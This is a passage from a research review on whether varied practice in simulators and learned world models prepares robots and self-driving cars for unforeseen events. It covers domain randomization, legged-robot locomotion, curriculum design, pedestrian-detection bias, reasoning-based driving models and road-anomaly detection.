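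The theorem is also narrower than its title suggests, because it covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not alter its surroundings, such as classifying an image. A car that brakes changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks like braking, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, extends it "even under mediation", meaning when the decision does affect the surroundings. The theorem also doesn't cover changes that add a new variable. Ice gives friction a new value, but a road that collapses into a sinkhole has a property the agent may never have had reason to represent.

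### A robot hand in a rubber glove

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the best-known experiments on varied physical practice. OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation, using the MuJoCo physics engine. Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the trained policy had to turn them with one hand without dropping the cube. The cube's friction and internal parts are hard to simulate accurately.

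The researchers let a program choose how varied the practice should be. The program began with a single simulated world based on measurements of the real robot. It repeatedly set one property, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. The program widened the range if the policy did well enough and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres. The policy had accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

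The researchers tested this method on a simpler task, turning a plain block to a series of requested positions. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand, with a maximum of 50 successes per trial. A policy trained with ranges that people had chosen averaged 2.7 successes, while one trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. A policy trained for longer, over the widest ranges, averaged 32.0.

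Hand-picked ranges had worked better in the group's previous project, in which one policy averaged 18.8 successes. But the same policy averaged only 4.0 when the researchers tested it again, presumably because they had since modified the equipment. Ranges tuned to one machine may therefore prepare a policy poorly for even small changes to that machine.

The researchers had the hand scramble a solved Rubik's cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one and requires 43 successful moves. Their best policy averaged 26.8 successful moves and completed the scramble in two of ten trials. It used sensors inside the cube to measure how far each face had turned. With cameras alone, it averaged 12.8 and never completed the scramble.

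Akkaya and colleagues then disturbed the real hand in ways the policy had not practised. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still made several successful moves under each condition, but they did not measure how often it failed, so these tests do not show how much the disturbances reduced its performance.

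Some of these disturbances differed more from the training conditions than others. A glove changes the friction and shape of the fingers, and the training had varied friction and geometry. Tied fingers are a harder test of premise 5, because no setting for friction or weight has the same effect.

The researchers did test a similar disturbance in simulation by disabling a random joint partway through a run. The policy failed more often at first and then improved as it adjusted, but it never performed as well as it did with every joint working. In undisturbed runs, it eventually took about four seconds to flip the cube, 1.6 seconds less than for its first flip. When the researchers erased its memory, it slowed down again.

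They also checked whether the policy's memory held information about the simulated world. From the memory, a small separate network could classify the cube as larger or smaller than average with more than 80% accuracy, although nobody had trained the policy to record size. For the weight of the Rubik's cube, the accuracy was only 50–60%, little better than guessing. So the policy did estimate some of the conditions it was in, as the second braking agent does. But it had several seconds of handling in which to do this, and a car that meets ice at a junction may get only one chance to brake.

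### A legged robot in mud and snow

The strongest evidence here for premise 5 comes from a four-legged robot called ANYmal. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained it in a physics simulator on rigid ground with shapes such as hills and steps. The robot walked without cameras or lidar, using sensors that tracked its joints and the movement of its body. As with the robot hand, a program chose the practice, favouring ground that the current policy could cross between 50% and 90% of the time so that the task was neither too easy nor too hard.

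Training directly from the robot's own sensors failed, so the researchers split the training into two stages. They first trained a "teacher" policy that received exact information from the simulator about the ground, including its shape and friction. A "student" policy then learned to imitate the teacher using only the robot's recent sensor readings. To do this well, the student had to infer what the ground was like from how the robot's legs had just moved.

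The researchers ran the student policy on real robots without further training. The robots walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water, none of which had been in the simulator. On moss they averaged 0.452 metres per second, compared with 0.199 under an established controller that did not use this kind of learning. In mud the speeds were 0.338 and 0.197. These figures understate the difference because they leave out the established controller's falls, after which a person had to set the robot upright. The learned controller never fell in the forest tests. In an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, it controlled two robots for four 60-minute missions without a failure.

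In an indoor test, the researchers measured more precisely the effect of one change that had not been simulated, a 10-kilogram load equal to 22.7% of the robot's weight. They ran ten trials at each of several step heights. The learned controller could still cross steps of up to 13.4 centimetres, while the older one could not cross any.

These results show that practice in a simulator can help a robot handle conditions the simulator does not contain. A likely explanation is that the robot had practised with effects like those of mud, because its training included different levels of friction, uneven footholds and sudden pushes, although it never included mud itself. To sensors in a leg, mud may resemble a combination of these, since the foot slides, comes to rest lower than expected and meets resistance when it lifts. If this is right, premise 5 should hold best for unforeseen events that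 affect an agent in familiar ways.

The robot could also learn about the ground by stepping on it, because it moved slowly and one bad step rarely made it fall. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it will walk off a cliff if commanded to. The ground feels normal until the last step, so practice at reacting to what its legs sense doesn't help. A car at speed often has a similar problem, because by the time it senses ice through its wheels, it may be too late to stop.

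Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) similarly report in *Learning fast and agile quadrupedal locomotion over complex terrain* that their four-legged robot, which also walks without seeing, can cross kinds of terrain missing from its simulated training. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) used a controller that senses the terrain ahead, and moved it from simulation to a physical robot without further training. The controller used 56% less energy for the distance travelled than a conventional learned controller and broke the robot's operating limits 96% less often. Those figures measure efficiency and keeping within limits, so they bear less on premise 5 than the tests in mud and with the extra load.

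### Choosing the practice automatically

The programs that chose practice for the hand and the legged robot belong to a wider family of methods. In one of these, unsupervised environment design, a program looks for worlds where the agent's regret is largest. Regret is the difference between the agent's result and the best possible one, the same gap used in the theory of domain randomization. It is zero both in worlds the agent has mastered and in worlds where nobody could succeed, so the program concentrates on worlds where the agent can still improve.

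In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), including Parker-Holder of the Genie project, applied this idea to learned world models. They used seven simple video games from Procgen, a collection in which a program can generate any number of levels with the same rules but different layouts. For each game, they collected a million steps of play on 200 levels from expert, medium-skill and random players. They then trained a world model to predict the next picture from the last four pictures and actions, and a second network to predict rewards and the end of the game.

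The agent practised only inside this world model. Each practice run began from a recorded picture and lasted between five and 22 steps. Half the time, the program chose the starting picture and the length of the run at random. Otherwise it returned to a start that had received a high score earlier. The scores were based on the quantity

δₜ = *r*ₜ + *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ),

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and *V*(*s*) is the total future reward the agent expects from state *s*. A positive δ means that a step turned out better than the agent expected, which suggests that it still has something to learn there.

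The researchers then tested the agents in the actual games, on levels outside the original 200. The table gives scores averaged over three training runs. The first column of scores shows the best result for each game among six methods that learn directly from the recordings, without a world model.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random practice | World model, chosen practice |
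|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

Random practice in the world model was hardly better than learning from the recordings, and in two games it was slightly worse. Chosen practice was 16% to 41% better than random practice across all seven games. Most of the benefit in these games evidently came from choosing which experience to repeat rather than from generating more of it.

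This is direct evidence that practice in a learned world model can help with situations nobody selected in advance. But the situations were new layouts under old rules, so they resemble the "reachable" events that a generator could produce if someone asked. The experiment does not test unfamiliar physics, because a CoinRun character jumps the same way on an unseen level as on the 200 recorded ones. The tests were also simulated, and doing better in an unseen maze does not show that an agent could drive on an unfamiliar street.

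The scoring rule would need to change before anyone used it to train for hazards. Güzel and colleagues count only positive values of δ, which correspond to pleasant surprises. An unexpected crash gives a negative value and adds nothing to the score, so the program could skip the situations a driving agent most needs to practise. A rule that also counted unpleasant surprises might repeatedly send the agent back to the world model's mistakes, because a car that vanishes or a wall that appears from nowhere is surprising too.

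One way to reduce those mistakes is to search for situations that the world model predicts badly. In *Adversarial Curriculum Generation for World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Leonetti (2026) trained an editing program to build such situations as small grid worlds, with objects such as keys, doors and lava. The model then learned from what actually happened in them. They report that this prepared it better for unseen tasks than training on randomly generated grids did. But the method requires correct outcomes, which the grid simulator supplied. For a car in deep floodwater, developers would have to get them from a trusted physics simulator or a real flooded road.

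### Friction as a number and ice as a picture

All the robots in this section trained in physics simulators. The two experiments with learned world models took place in games and grid worlds. The robot in the mud is therefore not evidence that practice in a system like Genie prepares machines for unfamiliar physics.

In a physics simulator, friction is a number that a program can vary while everything else stays the same. A world model that takes written prompts has no such setting. If an engineer types "icy road", the model may generate convincing ice but show the car stopping as if the road were dry, or stopping in 20 metres on one run and 40 on the next. An agent trained on such runs could not learn how friction really affects stopping distance. The generators that Kang and colleagues tested could not reproduce even simple motion correctly at speeds beyond those in their training videos,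 so developers also have little reason to assume that a varied set of generated worlds will include one that behaves like the real world.

Learned models can show a wider range of things than physics simulators can. Lee and colleagues wrote in 2020 that robotics simulators could not represent mud, snow or thick vegetation, all of which are common in videos. Developers could combine a learned model with a physics engine, as LucidSim did for its robot dog. To prepare a car for ice, they could vary the friction coefficient from 0.05 to 1.0 in the physics engine and have the learned model draw some slippery roads as shiny and others as ordinary wet asphalt. The agent would then learn that it cannot always see ice, and that it should sometimes test the brakes well before it needs them.

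## Varied practice and unfamiliar objects, people and situations

Mud was new to ANYmal but affected its legs in familiar ways. In many other unforeseen events, the agent has never met that kind of object or has not learned what it means, as with a child dressed as a washing machine. Friction varies along a scale, but no similar scale connects ordinary children to a child who looks like a household appliance. If a car mistakes the child for rubbish left at the kerb, it may get no sensor data showing the mistake until the child moves.

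### A child in an unfamiliar costume

Suppose the car's developers generated thousands of practice scenes with children dressed as witches, ghosts and dinosaurs, but none dressed as appliances. To safely pass a child dressed as a washing machine, the car has to detect that something is there, recognise it as a child, predict that the child may dash into the road, and leave enough room.

Detection depends mostly on lidar. Cardboard reflects laser pulses much as clothing does, so the costume should make little difference at close range. Further away, only a few pulses hit a small body, and a camera may detect it first. The general visual knowledge that a network has learned from a very large collection of pictures and text can help at that distance. Practice with generated costumes adds little to detection, because the car only has to find any solid object.

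Children are harder to detect than adults, even without a costume. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight public pedestrian detectors on real street photographs in which they had labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. One of the two most accurate detectors still missed 26% of the children, compared with 5% of the adults. At night, when children go trick-or-treating, the average miss rates rose to 63% for children and 38% for adults. The researchers had left out people who were mostly hidden or less than 50 pixels tall, who are harder to detect.

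The detectors work from single photographs without lidar, so the figures do not measure how well a Waymo car detects children. Whether generated practice could close the gap depends partly on its causes. Li and colleagues point out that children tend to take up less of the picture, as do the pedestrians that detectors miss. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all 24 of the best-performing methods it tested missed children more often than adults. It suggests that children are scarce in the training pictures, partly because they are often in school during working hours, and that they move in more varied ways. Generated scenes could supply more children who run, play and bend down, but they would help less with size, since a distant child would still cover only a few pixels.

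General visual knowledge probably helps most with recognising the child dressed as a washing machine. Photographs of children in home-made costumes are common online, so a large vision-language model may recognise this one even if nobody at the car company thought of it. Generated practice could teach a detector to use cues that don't depend on the costume, such as shoes below the cardboard, a child's way of walking or an adult holding the child's hand. But a detector could also get every practice scene right by learning to look for pointed hats, white sheets and long tails, and its developers might not notice until it failed to recognise the child in the washing machine costume.

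The car must next predict whether the child will dash. Lidar and video can show a dash only once it has begun, so the car has to know beforehand that the figure is a child and that children sometimes run into the road. If it has classified the costume as an abandoned appliance, it will predict that the object stays put. The surroundings can help, because a group of small figures carrying bags on the evening of 31 October makes another child likely. Generated practice can include dashes, but if every one comes from a child in one of the same few costumes, the car may learn to expect a dash only from children dressed that way. A child inside a box may also run more slowly than one dressed as a witch and see less of the road.

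Leaving enough room to stop for a child hardly depends on the child's costume. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car travelling at 10 m/s that takes half a second to start braking needs 12.3 metres to stop. If the child runs out 10 metres ahead, the car will still be moving at 5.6 m/s when it reaches the child. If it had already slowed to 7 m/s, it would need only 7.1 metres. Practice with children dressed as witches can teach a car to slow down early just as well as practice with children dressed as washing machines. But a policy that slows only for children it recognises will not slow for a child it fails to recognise, whereas one that slows for any unidentified child-sized object beside the road would leave enough room.

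Waymo said in a 2019 Halloween post that when its cars come across something unfamiliar, such as a group of people dressed as dinosaurs dancing on a corner, the system detects this and proceeds more cautiously. The company gave no figures for how often this works. The method also requires the car to detect that a scene is unfamiliar, which is a separate problem.

### What distorted photographs showed

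A simpler version of the costume problem is whether training on some kinds of distorted photograph helps a network with other kinds. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) compared networks with people on a dozen kinds of distortion. Networks trained on one kind beat people at it but generalised very poorly to others. For example, salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white, while uniform noise makes pixels randomly lighter or darker. Both look like interference on an old television to people, but training a network on the first did not prepare it for the second.

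In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, first released in 2019, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues extended the question to deliberate attacks. A common defence is to train a network on pictures that contain small, carefully chosen pixel changes. The researchers found that success against these changes poorly predicted success against attacks missing from training, such as warping the picture or adding artificial snow. Other training methods did better, so networks can acquire some resistance to attacks they have not met.

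*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reported more worrying results for training on artificial variety. The study tested 204 image-recognition models under 213 conditions. Robustness to distortions added by a computer carried over little, if at all, to natural changes, such as a newly collected set of photographs of the same kinds of object. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped, but it did so only sometimes and left most of the loss in accuracy.

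Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) later found, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, that artificially altered training pictures could help with real changes after all. One of their methods passed photographs through image-processing networks whose settings they had deliberately disturbed, which is a crude form of generated practice. Methods like this helped with unfamiliar textures and artistic styles, but not with photographs from different parts of the world. A shopfront in another country contains different things, and distorting the training photographs does not add them.

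Much larger datasets had a bigger effect. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a model called CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP and an older network trained on ImageNet's own photographs both scored 76.2% on the standard ImageNet test. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2% and the older network 25.2%.

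This could mean that CLIP had learned general concepts, so that it recognised a banana however someone drew it, or that its 400 million pictures included plenty of sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues investigated this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) by removing drawings and similar pictures from a large web dataset and training versions of CLIP on the remaining photographs. They found that examples in the same style as the test images explained a significant part of CLIP's usual performance. Large datasets therefore help partly because they leave fewer things unfamiliar. That is valuable to a car company, since the child in the washing machine is just as safe whether the car has learned a general concept or has seen similar examples. But this is the benefit described by premises 1 to 4, applied to a very long list of examples, and it does not extend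 to situations the data don't cover.

### Rare scenes from real drives

These studies asked networks to name what was in a picture, whereas two driving datasets test whether a model can choose a sensible path through an unusual scene. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 clips that Waymo selected from its own driving logs. In one batch of about 6.4 million miles, software flagged 6,888 miles as unusual, and people kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the batch. The clips include animals and furniture on the road, cyclists losing control and pedestrians behaving unexpectedly.

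To score a model, the researchers had experts rate three possible paths for the car in each scene from 0 to 10. If the model's path stays close enough to a rated path, it receives that path's rating, *s*. Otherwise it receives

*s* × 0.1^(*k* − 1),

where *k* is the distance between the paths divided by the permitted distance. At 11 m/s or more, the permitted distance after three seconds is 1 metre sideways or 4 metres along the road. A path 20% outside the limit around a perfect path thus scores 6.3. The best of the three results counts, averaged over two moments in the scene, and no score falls below 4. A harmless path that the experts did not consider can therefore receive the same score as one that ends in a crash.

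Xu and colleagues report that training on such clips raised one model's score on similar unusual scenes from 7.14 to 7.22. The model was a simplified driving system based on Google's Gemini. Adding more cameras raised the score to 7.30, and letting the model produce several answers raised it to 7.39. The researchers intended this as a check on the scoring method, not a thorough study of training. Still, a gain of 0.08 is small for real recordings, which have none of a generator's faults. About 2,000 training clips may be too few.

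The dataset also has limits as a test of the strong claim. The developers sorted the clips into 11 categories, most of them defined by rules, and used Gemini to find some of the clips by searching for particular unusual objects. So someone had to describe most of these events before a program could find them. Some cities appear only in the test set, so the test set does measure how well models handle new places. But the training and test clips were selected by the same process, and a model that has trained on one sofa in the road may be tested on another.

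### Reasoning models on unusual roads

A car could also acquire general knowledge without any practice. Some recent driving models write out their reasoning before they choose a path. Their developers hope that knowledge learned from text and pictures will help with events missing from the driving data. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, using a new dataset called KITScenes LongTail. It contains 1,000 nine-second scenes from German roads, including accidents, road closures, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Developers can name all of these, so the scenes are rare or difficult but not unforeseen.

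The score again runs from 0 to 10. A path like an expert's earns up to 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed up to 7, and a reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction up to 4. Leaving the road scores 1 and crashing scores 0. The table gives average scores for models that had not trained on the dataset. It also shows the effects of removing the reasoning, and of having a simple computer model of a vehicle carry out the actions stated in the reasoning.

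| Model | Type | Score | Reasoning removed | Stated actions carried out | Scenes where reasoning and actions fully agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Standard | 3.29 | – | – | – |
| DMAD | Standard | 3.52 | – | – | – |
| Epona | Driving world model | 2.74 | – | – | – |
| AutoVLA | Reasoning | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.90 | 29% |
| OneVL | Reasoning | 3.91 | 3.85 | 4.42 | 39% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Reasoning | 4.69 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 16% |
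| Alpamayo 2 | Reasoning | 5.06 | 5.10 | 4.69 | 14% |

All of the four reasoning models except AutoVLA beat both standard ones, and Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to unusual scenes. But the scores are low. Even Alpamayo 2 had a median of 3.5, the score for a path that matches none of the reference paths and has no penalty for discomfort.

Written reasoning does not seem to explain the advantage, since removing it changed the scores very little and slightly improved three of them. The better models may score higher because of larger networks or broader training data, but this comparison does not separate the two. In Xu and colleagues' results, AutoVLA also scored about the same as a lightweight model without a language model (7.556 and 7.543). The best entry, Poutine, used written reasoning and scored 7.986, but its developers had also trained it to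 maximise the score used in the test.

Epona is a world model, but its low score is not evidence about practice in generated worlds. *Epona* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from recorded drives to predict both the next camera picture and the car's own path over the next three seconds. It can plan a path without predicting any pictures. It learned to drive by predicting the paths in the recordings, not by trying out actions in scenes it had generated.

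The models' actions often contradicted their reasoning. In one example, a model's written reasoning was that part of its lane was closed and that it would slow down and steer left, but its planned path went straight ahead at the same speed. When reasoning and actions disagreed, the action stated in the reasoning was better 86% of the time for AutoVLA, excluding ties, but only 38% of the time for Alpamayo 2. Having the vehicle model carry out the stated actions improved the results of eight of the ten models in the wider test, which also included general-purpose systems. But scores under this approach can't go very high, since even an expert driver's actions scored only 5.93 when reduced to the same simple commands.

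A car of this kind might therefore describe the washing machine as a child in a costume and still drive past at full speed. Generated practice could help even if it taught the model nothing new about costumes, by rewarding the model for acting on what it already recognises. In *HERMES*, Tang, You and colleagues (2026) try to connect recognition to action more directly. A large vision-language model writes notes about the hazards in a scene and the risks of each response, and a smaller network uses the notes to plan a path. They report better results on Waymo's dataset than recent alternatives. But they prepared the notes in advance, and a car would need them in time to react.

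### Robots and small changes

Robot policies can fail after changes that people would barely notice. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven features of a set of simulated household tasks, including the camera's position, the lighting, the arrangement of objects and the robot arm's starting pose. The success rate of one well-known policy, π₀, fell from 94.2% on the original tasks to 15.8% with the camera in a different position and 6.6% with the arm starting in a different pose.

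The researchers then tested whether varied practice would help by training an existing policy on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations, which their software had produced in altered scenes. The table shows the policy's success rates before and after.

| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Arrangement of objects | 68.7% | 77.6% |
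| Arm's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| All changes | 67.9% | 79.5% |

Varied practice clearly helped, but mostly with camera changes. Everything took place in simulation, and the test scenes came from the same software as the training scenes. A new camera angle in the test was therefore another example of a kind of change the policy had already practised, rather than a new kind. To test whether varied practice prepares a policy for new kinds of change, the researchers would have to leave out one kind, such as camera position, train on the other six and see whether the policy coped better with a moved camera.

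Real surprises also tend to involve several changes at once. A costumed child may appear at night, in the rain and partly behind a parked car. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes 2,000 times each and found that the combined harm was greater than expected from each change's separate effect. So a policy trained on darkness and costumes separately may still have trouble with a costume in the dark.

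A newer result suggests that how a policy learns can matter more than how varied its practice is. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its policy, trained only on the original demonstrations, scores 87.8% overall on the same benchmark and 96.2% when the arm starts in a different pose. The policies differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, it appears that the weakness with new starting poses can be overcome, although 20,000 varied demonstrations had barely reduced it. *ΔWAM* reports that changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remain unsolved.

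### How variety could teach general concepts

The best case for the strong claim is that enough variety makes shortcuts fail. Suppose that 90% of generated costumes leave the child's face visible. A detector that looks for faces will do well until a costume hides one. If the developers generate ten costumes independently, there is a 35% chance that every face is visible and the shortcut never fails. With 100 costumes, the chance falls to about 0.003%. A single exception may not be enough to change what the detector learns, but 10,000 costumes would include about 1,000 exceptions. As more shortcuts fail, a growing share of the cues that still work have to do with being a child.

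A car also has far fewer possible responses than there are strange things on the road, which makes its task easier. It does not need to tell a washing machine from a refrigerator if it has learned that an upright object with feet may step off the kerb. CLIP's results suggest that very wide variety in training can achieve what the narrow distortions of 2018 could not, even if part of the gain came from familiar styles.

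### How the generator's habits become the agent's

The same calculation also counts against the claim, because variety removes a shortcut only if the generator sometimes produces examples in which the shortcut fails. If the generator always draws a visible face, perhaps because most photographs of children in costume show one, the chance that the shortcut survives is 100%, whether there are ten costumes or ten million.

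Fei and colleagues found a clear example of such a habit when they told robots to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the robots often went for the soup anyway. One policy did about as well on some tasks with no instruction. The policies probably had little need to use the words, because the scene usually made the task obvious in training. Training on more such scenes would have strengthened the habit.

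Once developers know about a habit like this, they can correct it by generating scenes that pair the same table with different instructions. Unknown habits are more dangerous. Using other AI systems to write the prompts and judge the responses may not reveal them, because those systems may share the generator's bias toward costumed children with visible faces. The agent would then pass every test its developers generated but fail when it met the child in the box.

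If developers ask for unusual objects mainly as hazards, the agent may learn that anything strange is dangerous, and brake hard for an inflatable snowman in a front garden. Developers would have to include harmless oddities in the practice too, and there are at least as many of those to think of as dangerous ones.

The driving and robot experiments above don't test the strong claim directly, because none combines practice in varied generated worlds with real events of a kind left out of that practice. Waymo's 11 categories would make such a test possible. Developers could train one copy of a driving policy on ordinary recordings, a second on the same recordings plus generated scenes from ten of the categories, and a third on the recordings plus as many generated ordinary scenes. They could then test all three on real clips from the eleventh category, such as animals and debris on the road.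 These would be held-out events, meaning a kind kept out of training and used only for testing. If the second copy did best, variety would be the likely reason, since the third would have had just as much generated practice.

The developers would have to check that the generated scenes contained no animals or debris. They could also repeat the test, leaving out each category in turn. A policy that had practised with pedestrians might do well with cyclists but no better than before with a mattress in the road. The pattern of gains would show how closely an unforeseen event has to resemble the practised ones before practice helps.

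## Training an agent to notice the unfamiliar and respond safely

Premise 5 may be stronger than safety requires. A car that has never practised with mattresses may only need to detect that the object ahead is unlike its training data and slow down or stop, without identifying it as a mattress. Generated practice could then prepare an agent for unforeseen events by teaching it when to raise an alarm and which fallback to choose.

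Neural networks do not reliably flag unfamiliar inputs by default. A network trained to sort pictures into ten classes assigns probabilities to those ten classes whatever the picture shows, and often gives one a high probability even when none is right.

### Learning from assorted oddities

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) tested a simple remedy. During training, they showed a network ordinary pictures along with a large assortment of odd ones, or outliers. For ordinary pictures, they trained it to give the correct class a high probability. For outliers, they trained it to give every class the same probability. The training program minimises

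E[−log *f*ᵧ(*x*)] + *λ* E[*H*(*U*, *f*(*x*′))],

where *x* is an ordinary picture, *f*ᵧ(*x*) the probability given to its correct class *y*, and *x*′ an outlier. The cross-entropy *H* is smallest when the network's probabilities match the uniform distribution *U*. The researchers set the weight *λ* to 0.5 for pictures. Afterwards, the network's highest class probability serves as the alarm. If there are ten classes and the highest probability is close to 10%, the picture is probably unfamiliar.

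One network learned to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. Its training outliers came from a huge collection of web pictures. The researchers tested it on odd pictures from other collections, with the alarm set to catch 95% of them. False alarms fell from 34.9% to 9.5% of ordinary pictures. For a network that classified photographs of places, they fell from 63.5% to 28.2%.

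Training on outliers helped even when they did not resemble the test pictures. A network for reading house numbers got better at flagging emojis after training with ordinary photographs as the outliers. This supports a weaker form of premise 5, that practice with some oddities helps an agent notice others.

The variety of outliers mattered more than their quantity. The CIFAR-10 network scored 78.5% on one measure of detection when Hendrycks and colleagues used 10 classes of outlier and 85.1% when they used 30, but further classes added almost nothing. Artificial outliers worked badly. Adding noise to ordinary pictures taught the network to recognise only that noise. Pictures from a generative adversarial network, an early type of image generator, raised the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 from 32.3% to 37.3%, and adding real outliers then reduced it to 11.8%.

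Image generators have improved greatly since 2018, so the comparison with real outliers may come out differently now. But the researchers also warned of a problem that remains: if outliers differ from ordinary examples in some easily learned way, a network can separate the two without learning to recognize the unfamiliar. A detector trained on generated sofas in real streets, for example, might learn to find traces of the generator. Developers could reduce this risk by having the generator insert ordinary cars and pedestrians too, so that its traces no longer distinguish the odd objects.

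### Unknown objects on real roads

Road-anomaly detectors apply the same idea to each pixel of a camera image. The network labels pixels as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and an extra score marks those that fit no known class. RoadObstacle21, one of the test sets, has 31 types of obstacle photographed in Germany and Switzerland. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) explains that the test set treats them all as a single category, "obstacle". That label is enough to trigger an alarm, but it doesn't help a car choose a response.

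Detectors have improved considerably on such tests. *OoDDINO* (2025) compares detectors on Lost & Found, a set of real photographs of small objects on roads. When set to catch 95% of the odd pixels, a method from 2017 wrongly flagged 10.4% of the ordinary ones, while RPL, from 2023, flagged 2.5%. Many detectors use outlier exposure, but not all do, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) groups them by whether they require it.

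In *ClimaOoD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether generated outliers can improve these detectors. Their system turns a map of a street's layout into a picture in a chosen kind of weather. It then adds an odd object, such as a sofa or a horse, at a plausible place on the road, scaled to its distance. They generated 10,230 training images with 93 kinds of odd object and used them to retrain four existing detectors. The table shows the percentage of ordinary pixels each detector wrongly flagged in real photographs, before and after retraining, when set to catch 95% of the pixels belonging to odd objects.

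| Test set | Kinds of odd object | RbA | RPL | Mask2Anomaly | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost & Found (Fishyscapes version) | 7 | 3.97 → 3.52 | 2.52 → 2.78 | 9.31 → 7.86 | 6.86 → 5.79 |
| RoadAnomaly | 21 | 6.07 → 5.21 | 17.75 → 14.32 | 13.94 → 11.59 | 6.88 → 5.42 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 26 | 8.42 → 7.35 | 7.22 → 5.98 | 2.39 → 2.18 | 6.02 → 4.85 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 31 | 0.04 → 0.03 | 0.09 → 0.12 | 0.16 → 0.13 | 1.59 → 1.38 |

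False alarms fell in 14 of the 16 comparisons, usually by 10% to 25%. The gains look modest partly because the original detectors had also learned from artificial outliers. In a closer comparison of RbA and RPL, the original training set consisted of objects pasted into street scenes or painted in by an older kind of generator. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of replacing artificial outliers with better ones. Adding them to the training of a detector that had seen none could help much more.

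A comparison using training sets of equal size also supports varying the scenes and weather. Generated city streets in clear weather reduced RbA's false-alarm rate on RoadAnomaly21 from 8.42% to 7.96%, and the full range of scenes and weather reduced it to 7.35%. Results on RoadObstacle21 were less consistent, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its objects being smaller than the generated ones. Biases in a generator's output can therefore limit an anomaly detector as well as a driving policy.

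The researchers do not report excluding from the 93 generated kinds any that also appear in the test photographs, so these are not clean tests on held-out events. If a detector trained on generated horses flags a real horse, it has detected a kind of event that was specifically included in its training.

The percentages also make the detectors look more precise than they are. Odd objects cover only 0.23% of the pixels in the Lost & Found test. Out of a million pixels, RbA would correctly flag about 2,200 and wrongly flag about 35,000, so only 6% of the flagged pixels would belong to an odd object. Engineers can set a stricter threshold, but the detector will miss more of the pixels that do.

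All four tests also involve odd objects, but many unfamiliar situations contain none. A junction where all the traffic lights are out, for example, contains only familiar objects. An agent can also fail to flag an unfamiliar object because it looks like a familiar one, as when a child dressed as a washing machine looks like rubbish left for collection.

### Prediction error as a measure of surprise

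A world model offers another kind of alarm because it continually predicts what the agent will observe. If the observation differs greatly from the prediction, something unusual may be happening. This could help the agent notice unusual events, such as a car suddenly rolling backwards down a hill, as well as unusual objects.

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, by Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), uses a measure called Bayesian surprise. The world model keeps a compressed description of the scene, *z*. Before the next sensor reading arrives, it assigns probabilities *p*(*z*) to the possible descriptions, and afterwards it computes revised probabilities *q*(*z*). The surprise is the divergence between them,

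Σ *q*(*z*) log [*q*(*z*)/*p*(*z*)].

Suppose a model gives a 1% probability that the lane ahead is blocked, and a new reading raises this to 95%. The surprise, calculated with natural logarithms, is about 4.2. If the model had started at 50%, a rise to 95% would produce a surprise of only 0.5.

The researchers used this measure to handle faulty sensors. They trained agents in two simulators, CARLA and Safety Gymnasium, then corrupted the sensor data with glare, jitter, random noise and other faults. When an agent has several sensors, it looks for a combination that produces little surprise and ignores the other sensors. It can work with fewer sensors because the researchers randomly switched some off during training.

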